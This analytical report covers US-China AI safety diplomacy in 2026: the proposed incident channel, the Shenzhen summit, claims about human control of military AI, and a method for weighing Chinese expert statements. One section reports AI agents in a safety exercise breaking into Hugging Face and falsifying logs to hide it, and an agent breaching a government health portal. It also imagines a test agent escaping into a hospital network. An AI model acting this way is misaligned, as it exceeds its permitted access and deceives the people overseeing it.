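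Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push Beijing to give testing powers to a few strong institutions, and expects any useful arrangement to take at least one to two years. It suggests starting with biological and other weapons rather than cyberattacks, since neither country wants terrorists to have such weapons and American anger about Chinese hacking makes cyberattacks hard to discuss. Bessent, who was worried about Mythos and the banks, had started with the harder subject, cyberattacks. Even testing for weapons risks could cause an argument, because Chinese researchers say they need access to a model to judge whether it is safe, which people in Washington may hear as a request for American technology.

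The argument is less convincing about the past. Asia Society says the Geneva talks lapsed mainly because generalists had run them, but Trump's team had little interest in continuing them, and better technical staff would not have changed that. Divided bureaucracies better explain why a meeting achieves little than why it never takes place. They may still have contributed to the delay in summer 2026, when Beijing needed months to choose its officials.

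### Unofficial contacts over the summer

Unofficial contacts continued during the wait. The American group that had visited Shanghai and Beijing in April had gone to discuss loss of control, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, and a bipartisan group of members of Congress had planned to visit the same cities. On May 26, CISS published a podcast about the new talks that Xiao had recorded after the summit with three Chinese participants in unofficial dialogues. One was Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research institute, the kind of participant missing from the 2023 Geneva meetings of company staff. The group discussed the danger of building AI into early-warning systems for war and what companies could contribute from their own experience.

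In June the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held its conference in the city's Zhongguancun technology district. Foreigners attended even though the academy is on the US Entity List. They included Whitfield Diffie, the American co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and a WIRED journalist whose article was titled *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too*. Some sessions covered recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI models could keep rewriting their own code to become more capable. The first of the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists drew up in Beijing in 2024 was meant to stop AI from doing this without human approval.

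The World AI Conference in Shanghai in July was bigger and more official. In the main speech, Xi promised training for developing countries and criticized countries that put their own security above that of others. Quartz reports that 29 countries signed up to a new AI cooperation organization based in Shanghai, which Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. But most of the event was a trade fair. An American visitor wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that many people in the exhibition hall had come for the humanoid robots.

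Triolo attended with two other contributors to Asia Society's China center. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes what they learned about Chinese chips, safety and regulation. Reuters also quoted Triolo that month on what the first meeting might achieve, and the Asia Society briefing on divided bureaucracies drew on his work. American commentary on the talks may therefore seem to agree because a few well-traveled people supplied much of it. Asia Society complains that American officials, including CAISI's, have not seriously engaged with Chinese safety researchers at international conferences, so Washington depends heavily on what these travelers report.

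## The incident channel and the Shenzhen summit, September to December 2026

The official AI talks promised in May began on September 20, 2026, four days before Trump received Xi at the White House. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. They used JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of the area, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

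Bessent proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He described this as a way to communicate, not a treaty. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei had earlier reported that the Americans would also raise AI-directed cyberattacks and would ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

Greer said the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which avoided the argument that had taken up much of the 2024 Geneva meeting. But Beijing had asked for looser controls more consistently than for anything else, so He Lifeng had to consider an American request without an obvious concession in return.

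Li told reporters the talks had been "not bad". The Chinese summary, published in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), was mostly about trade. It had one sentence on AI and did not mention Bessent's proposal. The two sides agreed to meet again about AI but set no date or place.

### One agreement, two texts

Beijing accepted the proposal within the week. The White House announced the agreement late on Friday, September 25, at the end of Xi's state visit, in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Earlier that day, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) had described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

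The table compares the American wording, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese wording in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "A dialogue on artificial intelligence" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "AI-related risks and benefits" |
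| Next meeting | "The next exchange will occur by November 2026" | "The next round to be held in November" |
| Incidents | "A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "A communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

In their accounts of Geneva, each government had left out the other's complaint. These two accounts match almost phrase for phrase, so officials had probably agreed on a common draft.

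The main difference between the two sides' accounts is the name. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". Xinhua's report did not mention any such agreement, and Chinese officials kept saying AI. On September 28 Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson, referred to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China had used nearly the same name for the Geneva talks. Guo also repeated Beijing's view that the UN should have the central role in governing AI.

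Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name doesn't limit what officials can discuss. But it could cause confusion, because researchers use the word for AI far more capable than people. When Zeng Yi calls for a halt to superintelligence, an American official who uses the word as Trump does could think Zeng wants to stop all AI.

News reports also disagreed about whether the November meeting would be the first. Yeni Şafak called it "inaugural", and Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* said the dialogue would "kick off" that month. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) treated a speech by Bessent in November as news of a launch. But both governments wrote "next", and China's commerce ministry had already called the New York talks a "first dialogue", so by the governments' count November would be the second round.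 If part of a trade meeting counts as a round, the two sides could keep their promise for November with another short conversation between trade negotiators.

The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought these limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. In his view, China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder.

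### What would trigger a notice

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report through the incident channel or what a notice would contain. The comparison some people made to the Cold War "red telephone" is a little misleading, because people imagine the red telephone as a line between two leaders in a nuclear crisis, whereas most AI incidents would begin with engineers who don't yet know what has happened.

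Several American experts suggested to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought it would likely be used when an autonomous agent got into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. An autonomous agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without waiting for a person. Such intrusions had already happened several times. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

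Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His threshold would produce fewer notices than Triolo's, but they would come later. Under Triolo's, the two governments might have to sort through many break-ins that did no damage.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents better, since no government would give notice of an attack it had ordered. It could still help with attacks by criminals, which neither government wants. Bessent had said future talks might cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors, as well as agents that nobody can control.

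Each government has to learn of an incident before it can send a useful notice. Triolo said both would first need domestic rules requiring the major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold and assign technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

The obvious candidates for the incident channel are the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, and China's Cyberspace Administration, though CAISI relies on companies' goodwill and the Cyberspace Administration rarely deals with foreigners. If Bessent and He Lifeng remained in charge, the first call could even go to a trade negotiator.

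### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is testing an agent's hacking skills on a closed network. On Monday the agent gets out, breaks into the computers of a hospital in Chengdu, and copies some passwords. On Wednesday the agent shuts down the system that schedules surgeries, and the hospital has to send patients elsewhere.

The company first has to notice the incident. If the agent falsifies its logs, as the Hugging Face agents did, the staff might not find out until Wednesday. The company then has to tell the US government, but if no law requires a report, its lawyers may want to wait until they know more.

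An American official next has to decide whether to inform Beijing. Triolo's trigger calls for a notice after Monday's break-in, but Chan's doesn't call for one until Wednesday, when the hospital loses its scheduling system. By then, Chinese investigators may have traced the intrusion to the United States and told their superiors it was an attack.

The notice could be short. It would give the time of the break-in and the network addresses the agent used, state that nobody had ordered the agent to enter the hospital, and say whether the company had shut it down. The Americans would probably leave out how the model works, how the company tests it, and any work the company does for the US military.

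They would find it harder to decide whether to reveal the software flaw that let the agent in. The hospital needs to know about the flaw to fix it. But American intelligence agencies might want to keep using it elsewhere, and Chinese agencies could use it against American hospitals that run the same software.

Beijing might also want to keep secret how its investigators found the intruder, whether the agent had reached other networks, and that the hospital treated senior officers. Triolo thought the channel could be useful even in tense periods but would last only if both sides protected sensitive information.

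Chinese officials would also have to believe that nobody had ordered the attack. Kelly and colleagues argue in their title that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. If the same two offices had exchanged a dozen notices about small incidents, the Chinese staff could compare this notice with earlier ones that had turned out to be true. A low threshold would help by giving the staff more practice.

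The channel would work differently if the agent had come from China. Someone in a third country could build an agent on an open-weight Chinese model and lose control of it, and the agent could then break into a hospital in Ohio. The Chinese developer would have no logs and might first hear of the incident on the news. According to Trivium China Podcast, about 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Chinese models. A channel that relies on reports from developers would therefore miss many incidents involving Chinese models, and Americans could think Beijing was hiding incidents it didn't know about.

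Beijing might also conceal a major AI incident. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, thinks its handling of COVID-19 suggests it would. Her comparison fits an accident in a Chinese laboratory better than the Chengdu case, where China would be the victim and have less to be embarrassed about. She also thinks only a major AI incident could change Beijing's mind about how to manage open-weight releases.

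### Concordia AI's visit to OpenAI

When Concordia AI's delegation visited OpenAI in October, the Americans mainly asked whether China would slow AI development if the United States did. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for a global slowdown until people understood the risks better. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. According to Trivium China Podcast, Washington and Beijing rejected the idea, and the state-run China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit".

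Concordia could at least explain why Chinese companies saw less need to slow down. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) gives part of the reason. American laboratories are working hard on AI that can build better AI, and some of their leaders think people could soon lose control of that process. Chinese companies are working on it too, but they have less computing power and think the dangerous point is a long way off. If anything, they are trying to go faster to catch up. Chinese policymakers also seem to think that point is far off, and worry more about political and social risks, such as deepfakes of leaders or chatbots that make users dependent on them.

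Schaefer thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem. If she and Chan are right, the Americans at OpenAI were asking for something China was unlikely to agree to soon, whatever the visitors wanted. Reporting incidents demands much less, because a company can do it without slowing down. OpenAI's staff also had useful experience to share, since their company's agents had caused the best-known incidents.

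### Bessent's speech in November

On November 10 Bessent spoke in New York at the 60th anniversary dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which also helps run the unofficial dialogue on the digital economy. He said the meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the new AI dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also records his warning that the countries should have no illusions about their differences.

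In May Bessent had talked about writing American practices into a protocol and spreading them to the world. "Exchange" was closer to what Chinese experts had asked for, but he may have changed his wording to be polite, since he was speaking to people who favor better relations with China, and the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, was present. Xie told the same audience that the future was bright but the road was winding. A Chinese-language report of the dinner, iFeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), quotes nothing from Bessent about testing models or reporting incidents.

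*Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy 2026) reports that officials had also scheduled technical discussions before the leaders met. MacCarthy thought China was ready to discuss cyberattacks, biological weapons and human control, partly because the Wuzhen committee had just published a report on frontier AI safety that used Western-style terms. The report is weak evidence about the Chinese delegation, because the committee has foreign members and exists largely to promote cooperation abroad, so it had good reason to use terms that foreigners would recognize.

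### New limits on chips

MacCarthy was writing during a scandal at an American AI chipmaker. A newspaper had reported that the company's chief executive had an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China called the accusation groundless, and the company said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised its secrets. The chief executive resigned on November 12. One columnist thought the scandal had ended the already faint hopes for the AI safety talks, while MacCarthy expected the talks to survive but chip controls to tighten.

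On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls by restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese companies had been renting computing power in data centers abroad, which let them use chips they were not allowed to buy. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

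Greer had kept chips out of the New York talks, but the two subjects still involved the same people. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Treasury, which Bessent heads, helped draft the new restrictions. Bessent therefore led the American side in discussions about shared AI risks while his department worked on limiting China's access to AI chips. If the Americans asked for information about Chinese models, a Chinese official could reasonably ask which of these aims the request served. The two countries can compete and still warn each other of accidents, as Bessent would argue, but such warnings require trust, which the chip dispute erodes.

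### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on November 19 at a state guesthouse in Shenzhen, alongside a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). It was their third meeting of the year. Xi had greeted Trump at the airport with a hug, breaking almost five decades of precedent.

In the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (Global Times (2026)). China also reported that both sides had promised to cooperate more on AI. A day after the meeting, the US government had not published its own account.

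Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was "good to have at least minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of the interview. The headline calls this an agreement, but Trump also said "we didn't get into the definition" of "minimum". The Global Times account doesn't mention guardrails. At most, the quotation shows that the two leaders liked the idea of some limits but didn't choose any.

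In Shenzhen, Trump also publicly opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, which he called "almost completely good", though he added that people had to watch it and be careful. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. So his comment to NBC was a slight softening at most.

### The claim about military decisions

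The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which was a more important result. AsiaOne carried the Reuters report of the interview as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

If Bessent was right, this went much further than Biden and Xi's 2024 promise, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But he described it in three ways in the same interview. He began with "any military decisions", then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and finally that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved". The last version is the narrowest, because it would still allow a general to order an attack and leave a thousand drones to choose their own targets. The first version would require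 a human to take part in each choice of target.

The Chinese readout supports only part of Bessent's account. Xi's sentence about human control covers all AI, presumably including weapons, but doesn't mention the military. Chinese officials had been saying much the same for years, including at Bletchley in 2023. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In 2024, both governments had included the nuclear promise in their published summaries.

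Bessent was at the meeting, so his account deserves some weight. The leaders may well have discussed military AI, and Beijing may have left it out because the Chinese army had not approved any wording. Or Trump may have raised the subject, Xi replied with his usual sentence about human control, and Bessent took that as a commitment. He was on television listing the achievements of Trump's trip, so he had a reason to interpret the exchange generously. Until Beijing confirms the agreement, it is safer to treat it as an American account of a conversation than as a Chinese commitment.

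A confirmed promise would still need details. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He agreed with the principle that Bessent described, but warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the two sides defined which decisions had to stay in human hands. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target takes part in the decision but may have no real chance to question the recommendation. Liao also complained that experts had worked out few concrete scenarios of how an AI mistake could start or widen a war. The talks on military crisis communications would be a natural place to develop these scenarios, since treasury and trade officials are not equipped to do so.

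In the same interview, Bessent said the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese AI models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead, though such attacks are an obvious subject for the incident channel.

### The talks at the end of 2026

The leaders' meeting evidently did not count as the November round. On November 24, a caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for November. Abiri wanted the two governments to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, the subject on which Bessent had said he hoped to exchange best practices.

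*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, reported that both sides had confirmed they would meet on November 27 and that their teams had been settling the agenda and participants in person and online. It said that officials were preparing the round through the two countries' trade consultations and that He and Bessent had chaired the September round. It did not say who would lead the Chinese side this time, though He would be the likely choice.

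There is no confirmation that the two sides met on November 27. They could have met without announcing it, or let the date slip as they did with Bessent's original target of mid-July. Both governments have agreed to set up the incident channel, but they have not announced a threshold, an office on either side or a start date.

Trade talks were moving faster. A working group on agriculture, part of the Board of Trade that the leaders had created in May, held its first meeting in Beijing on November 23 and 24. China's commerce ministry announced the meeting the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). Farm trade is an easier subject because both governments already have officials who work only on it, and each side knows what it wants to sell.

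Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The known agenda was mostly trade, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and a truce that expires on January 10, 2027. The leaders could also use the meeting to put Bessent's military claim in writing or announce that the incident channel was open, but neither government had said it planned to do either.

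The dispute over chips could get in the way before then. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Beijing needed to negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team before Miami and avoid new rare-earth controls, which could wreck the truce. Several bills to tighten chip controls were before Congress, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected Democrats to press for stricter enforcement when the new Congress met in January. A collapse of the truce could also halt the AI talks, since the same officials run both.

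## How far experts' statements have matched government action

Foreign analysts had to decide which Chinese statements reflected Beijing's position long before anyone worried about advanced AI, and they practiced mostly on newspapers and press conferences. Swaine, in *Chinese Leadership and Elite Responses to the U.S. Pacific Pivot*, a 2012 study of how China reacted to the Obama administration's greater attention to Asia, sorted such statements into three grades:

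- In an authoritative statement, an official or institution explicitly speaks for the regime. Statements by the government or the Party rank highest, then those of the Foreign Ministry, then those of its spokesperson, and finally answers at its daily press briefings. Editorials in the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, are also authoritative.
- In a quasi-authoritative statement, an important institution gives its view indirectly. These are mostly People's Daily articles under pen names such as Zhong Sheng, which sounds like "voice of the center".
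- Non-authoritative statements include scholars' signed articles and everything in Global Times, which belongs to the People's Daily but operates as a business.

A statement's grade of authority depends on the rank of the institution that issues it, not on how well informed the writer is. By this standard, everything Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao have said about AI is non-authoritative. Specialists also revise the grades. According to The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017), Swaine later moved Zhong Sheng's articles down to the upper end of the non-authoritative group.

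In the 2012 study, Swaine found only a handful of authoritative or quasi-authoritative statements on the new American policy, compared with about a hundred non-authoritative ones. Officials were restrained and mostly spoke in response to reporters' questions, while many commentators were hostile. An American who read only the commentators would have expected a much angrier response from Beijing than it gave. But Swaine also thought the leaders probably shared many of the commentators' suspicions, so a non-authoritative statement may still reflect the leaders' views even though it doesn't commit the government.

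Swaine's grades also don't measure influence, which Glaser and Saunders wanted to explain. They thought personal connections were arguably the most important source of influence and the hardest to document. Their best example was Wang Daohan, the first patron of then president Jiang Zemin, whose endorsement gave a report more weight in Beijing. Some posts could reduce a person's influence. The Institute of American Studies at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences employed many of China's best specialists on America, but other Chinese dismissed them as "eagle huggers" who were too soft on the United States. AI experts who spend much time with Western scientists could plausibly face the same suspicion.

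### A short procedure

Swaine's grades and Glaser and Saunders's advice suggest five checks for an American who hears a Chinese expert endorse something:

1. Look up the speaker's post and make sure it is current. A serving official can state policy. For anyone else, find out who asks for their advice and who reads it.
2. Note the outlet and the setting. Glaser and Saunders found that analysts were more likely to deliver deliberate messages at formal meetings, especially with officials present, and more likely to say what they thought in private. Junior analysts tended to agree with any senior colleague in the room.
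3. Look for Party wording and compare the dates. An expert who uses an unusual phrase before officials publish it may have inside knowledge. An expert who uses it afterwards may just have read the newspaper. Common phrases such as "human control" prove little in either case.
4. See who repeats the point. A scientist who gives the same warning for years probably believes it. If several institutes start making an unusual argument in the same week, someone may have asked them to, or they may all be responding to the same news.
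5. Wait for official action and compare the details. A binding rule is better evidence than a voluntary guideline, and a guideline is better than a speech.

The first four checks only help an outsider guess what the government thinks. The fifth can show that the guess was wrong, but this may take years.

### What one endorsement is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American official thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Beijing favors mandatory tests for loss of control. A Chinese expert then endorses the tests. The official estimates a 90 percent chance that the expert would do this if Beijing favored the tests, and a 60 percent chance if it didn't. The second estimate is high because the expert has worried about loss of control for years.

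If Beijing favors 40 of 100 such measures, and the expert endorses 36 of those 40 and 36 of the other 60, then Beijing favors half of the 72 measures the expert endorses. An endorsement should therefore raise the official's estimate of the chance that Beijing favors a measure from 40 percent to only 50 percent.

Now suppose the endorsement comes from a Foreign Ministry spokesman who endorses 95 percent of the measures Beijing favors and 5 percent of those it doesn't. He endorses 38 of the 40 measures Beijing favors and 3 of the other 60. Beijing favors 38 of the 41 measures he endorses, so the estimated chance that it favors this one rises to about 93 percent.

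The difference comes from the ratio between the two percentages. The expert is 1.5 times as likely to endorse a measure if Beijing favors it, and the spokesman is 19 times as likely. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

- Expert: 40/60 × 90/60 = 1, or even odds.
- Spokesman: 40/60 × 95/5 = 12.7, or odds of nearly 13 to 1.

By the same numbers, an expert's refusal to endorse a measure can be more informative than an endorsement. The expert declines to endorse 4 of the measures that Beijing favors and 24 of the others. If an expert who usually supports safety measures declines to endorse one, the estimated chance that Beijing favors it should fall from 40 percent to 14 percent (4 of 28).

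The spokesman's numbers are the less realistic ones because they are based on him always giving an answer, and real spokesmen avoid most subjects. If he endorsed only 30 percent of the measures Beijing favors and 1 percent of the others, an endorsement would raise the estimated chance that Beijing favors a measure to 95 percent, but silence would lower it only to 32 percent. Beijing's silence on a proposal is therefore weak evidence of rejection.

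Counting each expert as separate evidence is also risky. A second expert with the same percentages would raise the estimate from 50 to 60 percent only if the two had formed their views independently. Fifteen people based in China signed the Shanghai statement on AI deception in July 2025. Treating them as fifteen independent experts would raise the estimate above 99 percent, which is absurd because they signed one text at one meeting and the organizers had chosen them. Counting them as one or two experts would be more accurate.

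All of this concerns whether Beijing favors a measure. An endorsement alone doesn't show whether the expert helped persuade Beijing.

### The cases and their dates

Four cases since 2024 allow a comparison between what prominent Chinese experts wanted and what the government later did.

| What the experts wanted | When | What the government did | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines for dangerous AI abilities | March 2024 | Regulator's bodies listed similar dangers in a voluntary framework | September 2025 |
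| A Chinese AI safety institute | From mid-2024 | Approved an association of existing institutions | Launched February 2025 |
| A way to communicate about AI incidents | May 2026 | Accepted an American proposal for an incident channel | September 2026 |
| A prohibition on developing superintelligence | October 2025 | Criticized "fearmongering" when asked about a call for a slowdown | September 2026 |

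The first three look like matches. In each, the experts may have known what the government was planning, helped persuade it, or reacted to the same events as the officials. These explanations can overlap.

### Loss of control in Framework 2.0

Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework appeared eighteen months after the IDAIS scientists drew up their red lines in Beijing. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) count nearly thirty risks in the new version and judge that it treats catastrophic risks in more depth than the first version, from September 2024.

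The two documents are closest on weapons of mass destruction. The framework warns that terrorists could learn about such weapons from systems that look up documents before answering. It advises developers to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of their training data.

On loss of control, an appendix puts human control at the top of its principles and says people should keep the final decision. It suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. This resembles the immediate shutdown that the scientists demanded at Ditchley in 2023, though most people would think of an off switch first.

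The red lines were meant as prohibitions, but the framework is voluntary. They match only a small part of the framework, which also covers lost jobs, emotional dependence on chatbots and politically sensitive content. Sheehan and Singer expect control of political content to remain the priority in China's AI rules.

The Chinese IDAIS signatories could plausibly have influenced the framework by persuading colleagues, without going through a minister. The framework's acknowledgments include leading research laboratories and universities, influential technical bodies close to the government, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, so its drafters came from much the same circle as the signatories.

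Some signatories may have known that a framework was coming, since the first version appeared only six months after the red lines. Officials had also talked about human control before the red lines existed, as Wu Zhaohui did at Bletchley. Sheehan and Singer link the 2025 changes to events that everyone in the field was watching, mainly the spread of open models and the arrival of models that reason in steps. Most likely, the experts had some influence on officials, but much of the match came from both groups reacting to the same events.

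The framework is still useful evidence of what the regulator's specialists think, because they seem to have written it mainly for Chinese readers. They released it during a domestic cybersecurity week in mid-September, although the UN General Assembly met a week later. China instead used the UN meetings to present a vague plan for spreading AI through other countries' economies. The framework's official English translation and its few calls for international cooperation suggest that foreigners were a secondary audience.

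The framework has also led to work on standards within China. Four months after the first version, the standards committee published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labeling AI-generated content, are now in force. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organizations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks.

If a later standard required developers to test whether a model can copy itself or mislead regulators, the case that the scientists influenced officials would be much stronger. Those dangers are more distinctive than terrorism or the lack of an off switch, so officials would be less likely to have chosen them on their own.

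### The campaign for a safety institute

The institute is the best evidence that experts persuaded the government rather than merely knew its plans, because Sheehan's account is close to first-hand. In that account, experts pressed for an institute while the bureaucracy was still undecided, so there was no settled plan for them to know about.

But the experts were also reacting to an outside event, the first meeting of the international network of safety institutes. They could argue that China would be left out of the network, which officials might have worried about anyway. The Party's call in July 2024 for a system to supervise AI safety also helped, because it signaled that the Party wanted ideas, and Mokry thinks this kind of demand gives experts influence.

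According to AI Frontiers, many observers had read the July decision as a hint that Beijing would create a body to test advanced models. Instead, CnAISDA became mainly a channel for dealing with foreigners. The experts succeeded if they mostly wanted China represented abroad, but they got little of what they wanted if they were seeking a Chinese equivalent of Britain's institute.

This account also depends on what people told Sheehan and other foreigners. Some of those people may have been the campaigners themselves, who had reason to remember their own part as important. The association gave a new platform to several of the campaigners, including Fu Ying, Yao and Xue. Singer and colleagues call them "policy entrepreneurs", a term that suits people who promote an idea and wait for officials to need it.

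### Calls for incident communication

On May 12, 2026, Xiao Qian suggested that the two governments set up ways to communicate about AI incidents. Two days later, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning. By September 25, Beijing had agreed to an incident channel.

In this case, the two scholars' statements were an accurate guide to what Beijing would accept. But Washington proposed the channel, so the match is weak evidence that Chinese experts influenced the idea. At most, they may have made it easier for Chinese officials to agree. Xiao or Cai could have written reports reassuring officials that the channel was harmless, though there is no public sign that either did.

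The July break-in at Hugging Face also gave both governments a new reason to want a channel, so Chinese officials could have come to favor a direct line to Washington without any influence from Xiao.

American experts had discussed the subject with Chinese experts for some time, including at the Shanghai workshop on AI crises in July 2025. People who attended such meetings could have brought the idea to the Treasury. That would be a success for unofficial talks but little evidence of who influences Beijing.

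The match is less impressive when the experts' other proposals are counted. By late November the governments had announced no agreement on Xiao's three other suggestions, and Sun Chenghao's list that week was much longer than hers. If experts publish a dozen sensible proposals just before a summit, governments will probably adopt one of them even if no official reads the articles.

The timing was still sensible. Glaser and Saunders found that Chinese leaders became more open to experts' ideas before important meetings. Chinese specialists on America used the months before the 1997 summit between Presidents Jiang and Clinton to argue for a closer relationship.

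### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The clearest mismatch concerns a statement that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released on October 22, 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could do so safely and keep control, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement soon had almost 65,000 signatures, from people as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon.

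Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the call to halt superintelligence, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. The institute also lists Peng Zhang, presumably the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, among the company executives who signed. The evidence that Xue and Zeng signed is less direct. By the time they appeared on Senator Sanders's panel, they had backed a call to halt superintelligence, probably this one.

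Yao had already signed the first three IDAIS statements, as *International Dialogues on AI Safety* records. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". MIRI, an American research group, wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, so it has a reason to collect encouraging quotations, and its list exaggerates how common such views are in China. But the list does show that Yao's position has been consistent, which points to conviction by the fourth check above. He would probably have signed anyway, so his signature is weak evidence of Beijing's position.

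The Chinese government's closest response came almost eleven months later. On September 14, 2026, two days after Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown, a reporter asked Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry about it. Guo replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that the ministry also wanted AI to develop in an "open and inclusive" way.

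Guo's reply was authoritative, though at the lowest level Swaine lists. Global Times was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook", but its editorials don't commit the government. The head of the Ministry of State Security had recently written that China should speed up work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks. A minister's article deserves much more weight than a Global Times editorial, so Beijing apparently wanted faster work on AI risks at home while it rejected an American's plan for a slowdown.

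Guo was responding to Amodei's essay, not to the superintelligence statement, and the two proposals differ. The statement would prohibit superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe. Amodei wanted to pace the development of advanced AI in general, with independent evaluators inside the companies and more coordination between them. He also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, so even a Chinese official who favored a halt to superintelligence would have had trouble praising the essay.

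The timing was also poor, because a few days earlier three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models by training on their answers. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and accused Washington of pursuing a monopoly. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on advanced AI safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the computing power behind it. Guo may have been irritated more by this conflict between cooperation and restriction than by the idea of slowing down.

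Government action has only partly matched the experts' statements. There is no sign that Beijing adopted the prohibition they proposed, and when it had a chance to speak favorably of slowing down, it complained about fear instead. But it has not publicly ruled out limits on superintelligence, and two months after Guo's reply, Xi told Trump that AI must always remain under human control.

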